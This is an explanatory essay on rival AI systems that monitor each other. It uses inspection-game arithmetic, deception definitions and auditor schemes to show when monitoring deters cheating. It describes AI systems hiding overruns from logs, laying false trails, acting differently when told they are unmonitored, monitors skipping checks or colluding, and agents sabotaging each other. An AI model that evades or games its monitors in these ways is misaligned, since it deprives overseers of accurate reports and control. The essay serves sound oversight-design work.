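# Deception between rival AI systems that monitor each other, and how mutual monitoring can fail

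## What it means for two AI systems to watch each other

In mutual monitoring, each of two systems observes the other and can report or punish what it finds. Opposing lawyers do this in court, and so do states that inspect each other's weapons sites under a treaty. Several writers have proposed it for artificial intelligence because AI systems may come to act too fast and too often for human overseers to follow. But a system clever enough to watch another may also be clever enough to mislead it, so the success of mutual monitoring depends largely on whether the systems are better at detecting deception than at deceiving.

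In a simple example, rival firms run two AI systems, A and B, that share a pool of computing power. Each system has agreed to a limit on how much of the pool it uses, and each receives the other's logs, which record what the other has done. More computing power means faster work, so either system would gain by secretly exceeding its limit while the other kept to its own. A cannot see B's processors, only the logs that B's side produces.

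### Why people hope for it

David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, has argued since at least 2023 that AIs should police each other. In his WIRED essay of that year, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that rivals, rather than moral codes, restrained kings and tycoons, because in courts, markets, science and elections each side had a motive to expose the other's cheating. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability, and he thinks AI will need it because soon "only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs." Regulators, working at human pace, have to notice a new kind of misconduct, agree on a rule and enforce it. A rival system could denounce the misconduct as it happened, and nobody would have to define it in advance. Brin would reward an AI with resources such as extra memory or processing power whenever its whistle-blowing stops something bad. In his contribution to Brin, Hanson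 and Godwin's *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, he compares the rivals to lawyers, clever predators whom people already set on each other for everyone's benefit.

The scheme needs separate AIs of roughly equal strength. Brin wants each powerful system to keep an identifying core in one piece of hardware, so that customers and rivals can check whom they are dealing with and refuse business to any system without such a core. He added in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023) that rivalry is impossible between top-level AIs that a corporation or a politburo controls. Systems A and B do not meet this condition, because the rivalry is between the firms that run them and could end if the firms merged.

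A reader of Brin's blog worried that competing AIs would start an arms race, and pointed out that competitive games need referees. Brin agreed, and he expects some AIs to cheat whatever the rules are. He ends his WIRED essay by admitting that he does not know whether the idea will work, only that nothing else can. He made the second point more strongly in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (2026), where he called competition under well-defined incentives the only conceivable route to anything like a soft landing. He was reacting to an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions for one software project, and the agents sabotaged each other. Brin took the result as confirmation, but it also suggests that AI agents become rivals more easily than they hold each other accountable.

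The technologist Ramez Naam takes a similar view to Brin. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he says he would like the whole AI community to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He would reconsider his preference for many competing AIs if he believed that a single model could pose a material extinction risk by itself.

Speed lets a rival catch cheating, and the rewards are supposed to make it willing to do so, but neither makes its reports true. A system that earns memory for each report of cheating also earns it for false reports, unless somebody can tell which ones are false.

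### A bluff, worked through

Deception, in the sense that matters for monitoring, is intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief in order to gain by it. "Intentionally" and "belief" are awkward words to apply to machines, so in 2023 Francis Ward and co-authors defined both through behaviour. They used causal games, which are diagrams of a game whose arrows show what influences what, and what each player knows when it moves. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) summarise the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition when S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe it.

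On this account, T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the proposition to be false. S intends an outcome if it chose its policy in order to bring that outcome about. This is the case if S would be content to switch to some other policy were the outcome certain to happen whatever S did.

Sahbane and colleagues apply this to a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender chooses to defend or retreat, and the attacker sees that choice before deciding whether to attack. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The attacker gets 1 point for attacking a weak defender or not attacking a strong one. In each cell below, the defender's points come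 first.

| Defender's type and action | Attacker holds back | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Strong, retreats | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Weak, retreats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the attacker attacks every defender that retreats and no others. A weak defender then gets 1 point by honestly retreating and 2 by bluffing, so it bluffs, and both types defend. The attacker now sees only defended positions. Nine in ten of them are strong, so it holds back, which earns it 0.9 points on average, while attacking would earn 0.1.

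When the defender is weak, all the conditions for deception hold. The attacker acts as it would if it had seen a strong defender, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so it falsely believes the defender is strong. The defender intends the attacker to hold back, since a weak defender would retreat and collect 3 points instead of 2 if the attacker were guaranteed not to attack. The defender does not believe itself strong, because it has seen its own type and would behave the same whether it was strong or weak.

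The attacker can know the odds, and know that weak defenders always bluff, and still do best to trust the signal. In Ward's sense, it believes the defender is strong even though it puts the chance of that at 90 per cent, because belief in this sense is a matter of how one acts. The same arithmetic applies to A and B if "strong" means "within the limit", "defends" means "sends a clean log" and "attacks" means "lodges a complaint". If nine systems in ten comply, A may do best to accept every clean log while knowing that one in ten is false.

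### Equilibrium and mixed strategies

The bluffing defender and the trusting attacker are in equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing its strategy while the other kept its own. This makes the outcome stable, but it need not be fair or honest, and neither side has to like it.

Some games have no stable pair of fixed choices. One example is the war game with the same payoffs but only two strong defenders in every ten. If every weak defender bluffed, the attacker would do better to attack all defended positions, so weak defenders would stop bluffing. A defended position would then be a reliable sign of strength. The attacker would start trusting it again, and weak defenders would gain by bluffing.

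The game is stable when both sides use mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. With these numbers, a weak defender bluffs one time in four. Out of a hundred defenders, 20 are strong and defend, and 20 of the 80 weak ones also defend, so a defended position is as likely to be weak as strong and the attacker has no reason to prefer either response. The attacker attacks every defender that retreats and half of those that defend. A bluff then earns a weak defender 2 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1, the same as it gets by retreating.

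Randomness is useful to a monitoring system. If A randomly selects which of B's logs to examine closely, B cannot predict with certainty whether A will examine tonight's log, even if B has the selection probability.

### Deception, accident and reflex

*AI Deception* (2025) leaves intention out of its definition and counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. This makes deception easier to test for, because nobody has to establish what a machine intends. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) keep Ward's conditions and conclude that true statements and strategic omissions can deceive, but bugs and honest errors do not.

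A false log entry alone does not show a watcher that the other system is deceptive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit, but the system picked silence at random, not for its effect on anyone. A better sign of deceit is a pattern of falsehoods that benefit the system. For example, it might often deny trades it made, which protects its gains, but rarely confess to trades it never made. Even this pattern is incomplete evidence, because a biased coin could also produce it. The evidence is much stronger if the falsehoods change with what the recipient knows.

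Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, make a similar point with three examples in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. A dog whines at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. To distinguish the dog's behaviour from the poker player's, one has to vary what the target appears to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

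When enforcing a limit on computing power, the distinction between a faulty meter and a deceptive system hardly matters at first, because the limit has been exceeded either way. It matters later because a deceptive system, unlike a faulty meter, might get better at hiding overruns once somebody starts checking.

### Hiding the true, showing the false

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) recounts how the military strategists Bell and Whaley sorted deception by method. A deceiver can hide what is true (dissimulation, or concealment) or show what is false (simulation, or laying a false trail). B conceals a large job if it leaves the job out of its log, and lays a false trail if it records a job that never ran so that A investigates the wrong thing.

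Hiding and showing each have three variations, which *Lies We Can See* (2026) uses to label the conduct of AI agents in a social game with a hidden killer. The agents hide by masking (checking for witnesses first), repackaging (pretending to do a routine task while stalking someone) and dazzling (calling an emergency meeting at a disruptive moment). They show something false by mimicking a pattern that others trust, inventing an alibi, or acting as decoys by framing another player. Hiding and showing overlap in repackaging, because the killer hides the stalking by displaying a routine task. Bell and Whaley expected deceivers to combine the two methods.

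Concealment does not always produce a false belief. Liu and colleagues describe a driver in Paris with three possible destinations who takes a route that makes some progress towards all of them. An observer who cannot tell where the car is going is uncertain but not mistaken, so by Ward's test the driver has not yet deceived anyone. Under the agreement between A and B, however, a log with no sign of an overrun looks like compliance, so successfully omitting an overrun leaves A with a false belief.

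The two methods also call for different defences. Wider coverage helps A against concealment, because the missing fact may turn up somewhere else. It helps less against a false trail if B also controls the extra records. In that case, A needs a second source that B did not write.

### What a watcher can see

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, 2022) proved that in their framework no one can deceive an agent about something it observes directly. It therefore matters, in any monitoring arrangement, what the watcher observes and what it only infers. A watcher may have access to the other system's outward behaviour, its messages and written reasoning, or its code and internal states.

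Outward behaviour covers the jobs a system starts, the resources it uses and the prices it bids. A breach of the limit happens here, but a plan may not show in behaviour until the system carries it out. Messages and written reasoning can reveal a plan earlier. Many current AI systems work through a problem in text before they act, and a watcher who reads this text may find the intention stated outright. But the system being watched writes that text, and it may learn that someone is reading. Code and internal states (the program itself and the numerical activity inside it as it runs) are useful to a watcher because nobody produces them for an audience. They are also hard to interpret, and a firm has obvious reasons not to give them to a competitor.

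Logs can record more than outward behaviour. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends recording the messages agents exchange, the actions they take, and what they read from or write to memory, because monitoring is only as good as the logs available to it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that monitors cover every form of output an agent can produce, including the structure of its files and the timing of its actions, as well as its internal representations. Under the agreement between A and B, each side gets logs, but the firms have to negotiate whether those include messages and reasoning, and neither has offered its code.

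### What assurance would take

Assurance is justified confidence that the monitored system is complying. It requires a check that has known error rates and still works when the monitored system tries to defeat it. A clean report from the monitoring system provides none of this by itself.

The detection probability is the chance that an inspection reveals cheating that is taking place, and a false alarm is a signal of cheating when the other system has complied. Measuring how often either occurs requires cases where the right answer is already certain. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough such cases for deception, because labelling an example as strategic deception means making claims about a model's beliefs and goals. Detection is easier to measure for the limit on computing power, because the firms could stage overruns at times unknown to the watcher and count how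 many it catches. That would give a detection probability for staged overruns, but B's real ones might be harder to find if B were trying to hide them.

The monitor also needs a reason to look and to report truthfully. Checking B uses computing power that A could use for its own work. Customers don't reward A for truthfully reporting that B complied, while a false accusation might hurt B, its competitor.

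B knows that A reads its logs, because the agreement provides for it, so any method that relies on B's ignorance probably won't work for long. Testers can check for trouble with what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls a honeypot evaluation. They tell an agent in one run that it is under evaluation and in another that no monitoring is active, keep everything else the same, and compare its behaviour. A difference is a bad sign, but the lack of one is weaker evidence, because the agent may not believe what the testers tell it.

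Customers, regulators and the public depend on the limit holding, but they mostly see what A and B choose to tell them. If A reports that it found no breach, B may have complied, B may have cheated without A noticing, or A may never have looked. A may also have found a breach and kept quiet, perhaps to use it as leverage or as its half of a bargain with B, though how readily AI systems would strike such bargains is in dispute. The report reads the same in every case, so outsiders can't tell from it whether B complied, even when A knows.

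## Why inspection deters some cheating but not all of it

Suppose A always reports truthfully and B receives a penalty whenever A catches it over the limit. B will still cheat some of the time. Inspecting uses computing power, so if A were sure that B was complying, A would stop inspecting, and then B could cheat safely.

Game theorists call this problem the inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, is keeping a rule that it would gain by breaking. The game comes from arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. Four years later Michael Maschler asked what changes if the inspector announces its plan in advance. When Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) surveyed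 the field in *Inspection games*, the game was also being applied to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. They treat an inspection as a statistical test in which the inspectee is an opponent who can manipulate the data.

### The equilibrium, step by step

Suppose A is the inspector and B is the inspectee for a single night. B gains 2 points if it exceeds the limit unnoticed and loses 8 if A catches it. A loses 1 point if it examines B's log properly and 10 if B cheats unnoticed. We assume for now that an examination always reveals cheating and that A can then undo the harm. A's points come first in each cell.

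| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A inspects | −1, 0 | −1, −8 |
| A does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If A always inspects, B complies, so A does better to stop inspecting. B then cheats, so A does better to start again. Both sides therefore have to use mixed strategies, and *Mixed and Continuous Strategies* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives a simple way to find them. The method relies on the fact that a player who mixes two actions must expect the same payoff from each, or it would drop the worse one.

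If A inspects with probability p, B gets 0 by complying and an average of 2 − 10p by cheating, because it gains 2 when A doesn't inspect and loses 8 when A does. These are equal when p is 0.2. If B cheats with probability q, A loses 1 point by inspecting, whatever B does, and an average of 10q by not inspecting. These are equal when q is 0.1. So A inspects one log in five, and B cheats one night in ten.

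Oddly, each side's probability in this result depends only on the other side's payoffs. Given how often A inspects, B would do just as well by cheating every night or never, but one night in ten is the only rate at which A is willing to inspect sometimes and not always. Rasmusen admits that this makes the equilibrium fragile, since a small change in B's rate doesn't affect B's payoff until A responds. He also offers a more natural reading, in which A faces a system drawn from a large population, one in ten of which always cheats, and can't tell which kind it has met.

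Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, found an equilibrium of the same form between an AI that solves problems and an AI that audits the answers. They warn that learning systems will not, in general, drift towards it. Their remedy is a controller that keeps changing both systems' rewards during training. On programming benchmarks, it cut a small language model's false answers by up to 52 per cent. Rival firms have no such controller over A and B, so the figures of 0.2 and 0.1 are a reference point and may poorly predict what happens in any particular week.

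*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, which allows a rough comparison with real behaviour. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the city's actual figures were close to this. Fines should also exactly cover the cost of inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus's main explanation was that the checks weren't purely random, because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. Any pattern in which logs A chooses to inspect would help B in the same way.

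### Heavier penalties

If the penalty rises from 8 to 18, cheating earns B an average of 2 − 20p, and A needs to inspect only one night in ten, half as often as before. B still cheats one night in ten, because A's payoffs haven't changed.

Suppose the new penalty led B to cheat only one night in twenty. A would then lose half a point on average by leaving a log unread and a full point by reading it, so A would stop reading. The penalty of 18 doesn't deter B when A isn't reading the logs, so B would cheat more, until reading became worthwhile for A again. Neither side ends up better off. A loses 0.1 points a night less to inspections but 0.1 more to cheating that it misses.

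Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, uses this reasoning to explain why many field studies did not find that harsher punishment reduces crime. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) calls it the strategic incentive effect, meaning that one side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. The field results could also have other explanations, such as offenders not knowing the penalties.

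The effect depends on A gaining nothing from the penalty. In Avenhaus's model of Munich, the transport authority keeps the fines, and the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves fare-dodging. B's rate of cheating depends on A's incentives, so B would cheat less if A were rewarded for catching B or lost less by inspecting. If A lost half a point instead of one by examining a log, B would cheat one night in twenty.

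### Inspections that miss things

Real inspections miss some cheating. If an inspection catches cheating with probability d, B's average payoff from cheating is 2 − 10pd, so A has to inspect with probability p = 0.2/d to make B indifferent between cheating and not cheating. An inspection now saves A an average of 10qd points and still uses up 1 point, so B cheats with probability q = 0.1/d, which makes A indifferent about inspecting.

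| Detection probability | A inspects | B cheats | A catches B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of nights | 10% of nights | 2% of nights |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When d is below 0.2, no inspection rate deters B, because B gains on average by cheating even if A reads every log. A keeps reading logs as long as d is above 0.1, because the breaches it catches justify the effort. Below 0.1, A does better to stop.

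A regulator who counted A's catches could easily misread them. Between the first row and the fourth, A's inspections get worse, yet A catches more breaches. If the number of breaches found doubles, A's inspections may have improved, or they may have worsened and B has noticed and is cheating more.

In Avenhaus's general version, compliance requires the chance of missing a violation to be below 1/(1 + gain/penalty). With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 8, that limit is 0.8, which matches the detection threshold of 0.2. A heavier penalty does help here, because raising it to 18 lowers the detection threshold to 0.1. The firms also need to measure d correctly. If the penalty is 8 and A catches half of the overruns that the firms stage as tests but only 15 per cent of the ones B tries to hide, the firms will wrongly think that B is deterred.

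False alarms weaken deterrence further, because B can be penalised even when it complies. Suppose that d is 0.5, that one in ten examinations of an innocent log wrongly reports a breach, and that B loses the full 8 points for each false alarm. A would then have to examine 48 per cent of logs, up from 40, to leave B indifferent between cheating and complying.

### When both sides inspect

In mutual monitoring, B also inspects A. If both systems have the same payoffs in each role, and each system's total is the sum of its payoffs from the two roles, the two-sided game splits into two separate copies of the one-sided game. This is because A's payoff from reading B's log doesn't depend on whether A is cheating. When d is 1, each system complies on 90 per cent of nights, so both comply on 81 per cent. When d is 0.5, each complies on 80 per cent, so both comply on 64 per cent.

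This is much better than no monitoring. Without it, both systems would cheat every night, and each would gain 2 points and lose 10. With it, each loses an average of 1 point a night when d is 1 and 2 points when d is 0.5. If they could trust each other, they would lose nothing.

Because most logs are never read, most cheating goes unreported. A night without a report is therefore only weak evidence that both systems complied. With perfect detection, 96 per cent of nights pass without a report of cheating, and both systems complied on 84 per cent of those nights. An observer who hears of no breach should raise their estimate of the chance that both complied only from 81 to 84 per cent. When d is 0.5, the estimate rises from 64 to 69 per cent.

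These figures assume that both systems know all the payoffs and choose at the same moment, that no night affects another, that reports are truthful, that there are no false alarms, and that somebody reliably imposes the penalties. Adding up the payoffs is also a strong assumption for rivals, because computing power that A spends on inspecting isn't available for its own overruns, and a cheating system might prefer not to start a quarrel by accusing the other. If the choices are linked in these ways, the cheating rates may change. Even if each system still cheated one night in ten, both could comply on 80 to 90 per cent of nights, depending on how often they cheated on the same night.

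### Announcing the inspection rate

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, noticed that an inspector can announce how often it will inspect, but the other party can't announce how often it will cheat because it has already promised to comply. Game theorists call the resulting game inspector leadership.

Suppose A publicly commits to examining 21 per cent of B's logs, and B believes it. Cheating would now lose B an average of 0.1 points (2 − 2.1), so B complies every night. A's expected loss falls from 1 point a night to 0.21. Any rate just above 20 per cent is enough to deter B, so A can reduce its loss to about 0.2. A reads hardly more logs than before, but no longer suffers the undetected cheating that caused most of its loss.

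Heavier penalties are useful once A has committed. With a penalty of 18, A can secure compliance by examining just over one log in ten, so it can inspect less without more cheating. Imperfect detection raises A's loss under commitment to about 0.4 points when d is 0.5, but that is still a fifth of its loss without commitment. If both systems can commit, both comply.

Inspectors in various international safeguards systems already announce their strategy in advance, according to Avenhaus and Okada (1992). *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* extends this idea to inspections over many stages, with both false alarms and missed violations. The inspector announces which observations will make it raise the alarm, and under reasonable assumptions the inspectee then complies.

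However, successful deterrence makes alarms harder to interpret. O'Neill (1991) argued in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that a better system might give American officials less of the unambiguous evidence they wanted about Soviet compliance. As inspection deters more cheating, a smaller share of its alarms come from real violations. Suppose an examination never misses cheating but wrongly flags an innocent system 5 per cent of the time. If B cheats one night in ten, 69 per cent of alarms are genuine, but if it cheats one night in a hundred, only 17 per cent are.

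### What makes the promise believable

Once B complies, A loses a point on every examination and finds nothing, so A would gain by quietly skipping them. Rasmusen makes the same argument about tax audits, which have to go ahead even when the taxpayers obey. If B expects A to skip examinations, it will cheat, so the commitment works only if A can't secretly abandon it.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes an inspector who lets a "roulette wheel" decide when to inspect, with odds that the other side can verify. A and B could choose which logs A has to examine with a public random number that neither firm controls, drawn after B has filed its log. The draw wouldn't show that A had examined the logs carefully. Workers at a factory can see an arms inspector arrive, but nobody on B's side can see A reading a file that it already holds. To show that it had examined the logs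 carefully, A would have to publish some result that only a full examination could produce.

Even if B could see every inspection, it would need a long record to check the rate. If A inspects on 20 per cent of nights, it will average 20 inspections in a hundred nights, but by chance the number will often fall anywhere between 12 and 28. If A let its rate slip to 15 per cent, B might not be able to tell for months. A's reputation may help if the two deal with each other for long enough.

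The penalty must also be believable. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, considered how likely the risk of detection alone was to deter a potential violator, who must also fear consequences that outweigh the gain. He examined possible consequences, from world opinion and the injured country's political reaction to military measures that restore the balance or go further. Rival states have to impose most of these penalties themselves, whereas firms can ask a court or regulator to do it.

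*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two powers that agree to pause the development of advanced AI, where a country that catches the other cheating responds by resuming its own development. This deters cheating only if there is still time for the response to matter. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a secret project starts, the less time it needs to reach the frontier. In Gan's worked example, the weaker power would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years later. As the time to respond shrinks, deterrence requires more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits.

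On these numbers, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the start. Gan assumed the payoffs for illustration, so these durations aren't predictions. But the same mechanism would affect A and B if A became less able to retaliate. If B lost only 2 points for getting caught instead of 8, A would need to examine half of all logs to deter B, and couldn't deter B at all if the detection probability were below 0.5.

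### Inspections that run out

An inspector often has a fixed number of inspections to spread over time, as in Dresher's original problem. In von Stengel's version, A has fewer inspections than nights, and B can count the inspections as they happen. The game ends if A catches B. Otherwise, the players face the same game again the next night, with one night fewer and perhaps one inspection fewer. Von Stengel therefore calls the game recursive, and he solves it by working back from the last night.

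If A has one inspection to use over n nights, it should use it on the first night with probability 1/(n + b), where b is the penalty divided by the gain from cheating. Here b is 4, so over ten nights the probability is 1/14. Each of the first nine nights has a 1/14 chance of being the one A inspects, and the last has a 5/14 chance. A tends to hold the inspection back because B can cheat freely once A has used it. The table below applies von Stengel's formulas to a ten-night period in which B wants to cheat once.

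| Inspections for ten nights | Chance A inspects on the first night | B's expected gain | Chance B gets a safe night if A has committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1.29 | 64% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.71 | 36% |
| 3 | 17% | 0.32 | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.03 | 1% |

As the budget grows, the chance of an inspection on the first night approaches one in five, the same as in the single-night game. The last column shows the effect of leadership when inspections are limited. If A commits to its random schedule, B complies while any inspections remain and cheats as soon as they run out. When A has only one inspection, it is used before the final night 64 per cent of the time.

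A's best inspection schedule is the same whether or not B has already cheated undetected, and however often B means to cheat. A therefore doesn't need to know either of these things, and it can't find out what B did on nights when it didn't look. Von Stengel proved that the best schedule stays the same only if the penalty is proportional to what B would have gained from the particular violation. A flat fine for small and large overruns alike would not meet this condition.

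The advice also changes if the game continues after a catch. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis imagine someone who has twenty days to get rid of twenty truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one load a day in the river. Disposing of a load legally costs half as much as getting caught dumping it, and the dumping can continue after a catch. An inspector who can inspect on only one day should choose the first day with probability 1/2. A and B would therefore need to know whether a first breach ends their agreement before they could work out a sensible inspection schedule.

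Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections, using a public randomising device, instead of their number. If A examines each log with an independent chance of 21 per cent, B risks inspection every time, though A needs enough capacity for periods when chance selects more logs than expected. Hiding the inspections would also stop B from working out when A had none left, but then B couldn't check that A was keeping to the promised rate.

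## What gives a monitor a reason to monitor

In the inspection game, A read B's logs because it lost 10 points for each night that B cheated undetected, and A always reported what it found. Suppose instead that B's overruns mostly slow down other users of the pool. A still loses a point for each log it reads, and nobody else can tell whether it has read one. A's best strategy is then to read no logs and report every night that B complied.

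Somebody could check A, but the checker would face the same temptation, and so would whoever checked the checker. Hurwicz (2007) suggested in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, that a finite number of guards might be enough if they formed a circle. One guard protects the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first watches the third. A and B form a circle of two. But the circle works only if watching somebody makes them truthful, which is doubtful when watching takes effort or resources. Strulovici (2021) adds in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that guards in a circle have some control over their own guards, which makes it easier for them to collude.

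### Questions with known answers

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the money in the till with each night's bills. She is too busy to check his work, so she has only his word. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob will give whichever report earns the bonus without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

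In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to find out which report will earn his wage.

Suppose counting takes Bob effort worth 1 point, and Ann takes money one night in ten. Using a formula that Rahman gives for a similar case, she pays him 10 points for correctly reporting a mismatch and 1.11 for correctly reporting none. If Bob counts, he earns an average of 2 points a night, or 1 after subtracting his effort. If he reports "no mismatch" every night without counting, he earns 1.11 points on nine nights in ten, which averages 1. If he always reports a mismatch, he earns 10 points one night in ten, which also averages 1. Since all three options are equal, Ann can make counting the best by raising both payments slightly. Once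 Bob has counted, he earns more by reporting truthfully, because Ann pays only for correct reports.

| How often Ann takes money | Pay for a correct "no mismatch" | Pay for a correct "mismatch" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of nights | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 100 |

The rarer the tests, the larger the prize must be, but Ann still pays an average of 2 points a night. She could instead pay the same wage for either correct answer, but with tests one night in ten, that wage would have to exceed 10 points, because Bob could be right nine times in ten without counting.

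So far, only Ann has taken money. Suppose she tests Bob one night in twenty, and a waiter steals on one in ten of the other nights. When Bob finds a mismatch, the waiter is almost twice as likely as Ann to have taken the money. If Ann pays the same wage for either correct answer, Bob earns more by reporting no mismatch, and she never hears about the thefts. If she pays 20 points for a correct "mismatch" and 1.05 for a correct "no mismatch", Bob still reports what he finds, because a one-in-three chance of 20 points is worth more than a two-in-three chance of 1.05. But he loses his wage whenever he truthfully reports the waiter's theft, so Ann has to raise both payments by about 11 per cent to keep him counting.

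Rahman points out that similar tests are common. Airport security managers superimpose images of bombs on the screens of baggage inspectors, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see who hands them in.

### Where the regress stops

Rahman's main example has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner wants Friday always to work and Robinson never to monitor, since monitoring produces nothing. No contract can achieve exactly this. If Robinson never monitors, Friday's pay can't depend on whether he works, so he won't work.

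But the owner can get close. He might secretly ask Robinson to monitor one day in a hundred, and pay Friday slightly over 100 points if Robinson reports that Friday worked that day. He also occasionally asks Friday to shirk, to test Robinson. Rahman calls a plan enforceable if some set of payments makes it best for each person to follow instructions and report honestly, provided the others do. A plan is virtually enforceable if there are enforceable plans as close to it as one likes.

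He proved that a plan is virtually enforceable whatever the people involved want if and only if every departure from its prescribed actions is detectable. A departure is detectable if it changes the probabilities of the reports for at least one combination of the others' possible actions. Different tests can expose different departures. If Ann takes money, she exposes a Bob who always reports "no mismatch", and if she leaves the till alone, she exposes a Bob who always reports a mismatch.

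The owner's ideal plan doesn't include monitoring, so the theorem doesn't require every way of skimping on monitoring to be detectable. If the owner can detect a way of skimping, he can make it unprofitable. If he can never detect it, it must produce the same reports as proper monitoring whatever Friday does. It therefore catches Friday just as well, and the owner can let Robinson do it. Robinson might then skimp on this easier method, but the same argument applies again. Because Robinson has a finite number of possible actions, repeating the argument eventually leads to a method he can't skimp on both profitably and undetectably.

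Rahman concluded in the 2009 version of *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* that, heuristically, "nobody needs to monitor the monitor". He qualified this in the 2010 version, where the owner uses the tests to monitor Robinson, but nobody needs to monitor the departures that no test could reveal.

The theorem assumes that people care only about their average payoff, and that the owner can commit to the contract and pay whatever amount it requires. If pay is capped, the tests can't be too rare. For example, if Ann can't pay more than 20 points, she has to test Bob at least one night in twenty.

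Detectability can fail too. In one of Rahman's examples, Friday can play solitaire, which looks like work to Robinson and which Friday likes at least as much as working, so no contract can get him to work. Likewise, if B can exceed its limit in a way that leaves the same log as compliance, rewarding A for reading the logs won't stop B.

### An auditor for A and B

An auditor whom both firms accept could play Ann's part. One night in twenty, the auditor secretly tells B to exceed its limit. After B files its log, a random draw gives A a 21 per cent chance of having to read it, which was just enough to deter B in the inspection game. When A has to read the log, A's firm earns slightly over 20 points for reporting an overrun that the auditor ordered, or slightly over 1.05 points for reporting a clean log on a night when the auditor ordered none. B gets the usual penalty if A catches an overrun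 that the auditor didn't order.

In the inspection game, A had no reason to keep reading once B complied. The staged overruns give A a reason, but they mean that B exceeds the limit on 5 per cent of nights. The auditor can choose nights when an overrun would do little harm.

A bounty for catching real breaches can't replace the tests. If A earns 100 points for each breach it catches and loses nothing for those it misses, it stops reading once B cheats less than one night in a hundred. Agarwal and colleagues find the same limit in their model of an AI auditor. Unless checking is free, rewards for catching errors can't keep the auditor always checking while the other AI always behaves.

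In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a fixed AI verifier to reward a monitor for truthful reports. The monitor gains c points for exposing real deception, gets nothing for a correct all-clear and loses c for any wrong report. They proved that, in every equilibrium, the monitor reports correctly and the agent doesn't deceive, as long as the verifier's average scoring error is always below c/2 and the agent's penalties outweigh its gains. A correct report should score at least c points more than a wrong one, so it still scores higher on average even if errors lower its score and raise the wrong report's score by almost c/2 each.

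In experiments with small language models, this method reduced deception more than the strongest alternatives did, even when the monitor was notably weaker than the agent. But the monitor in Li and colleagues' game reads the agent's full record without losing any points. If it lost 1 point for each record it read and c were 5, it would score higher by giving an all-clear without reading whenever fewer than one record in ten contained deception. Planted tests are therefore still needed even when verification is accurate.

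The tests have to resemble real cheating. If B makes no effort to hide the staged overruns, A can earn its fee with a quick search for obvious ones and never look for anything subtler. The auditor could pay B whenever A misses a staged overrun, but this would also give B practice at hiding overruns.

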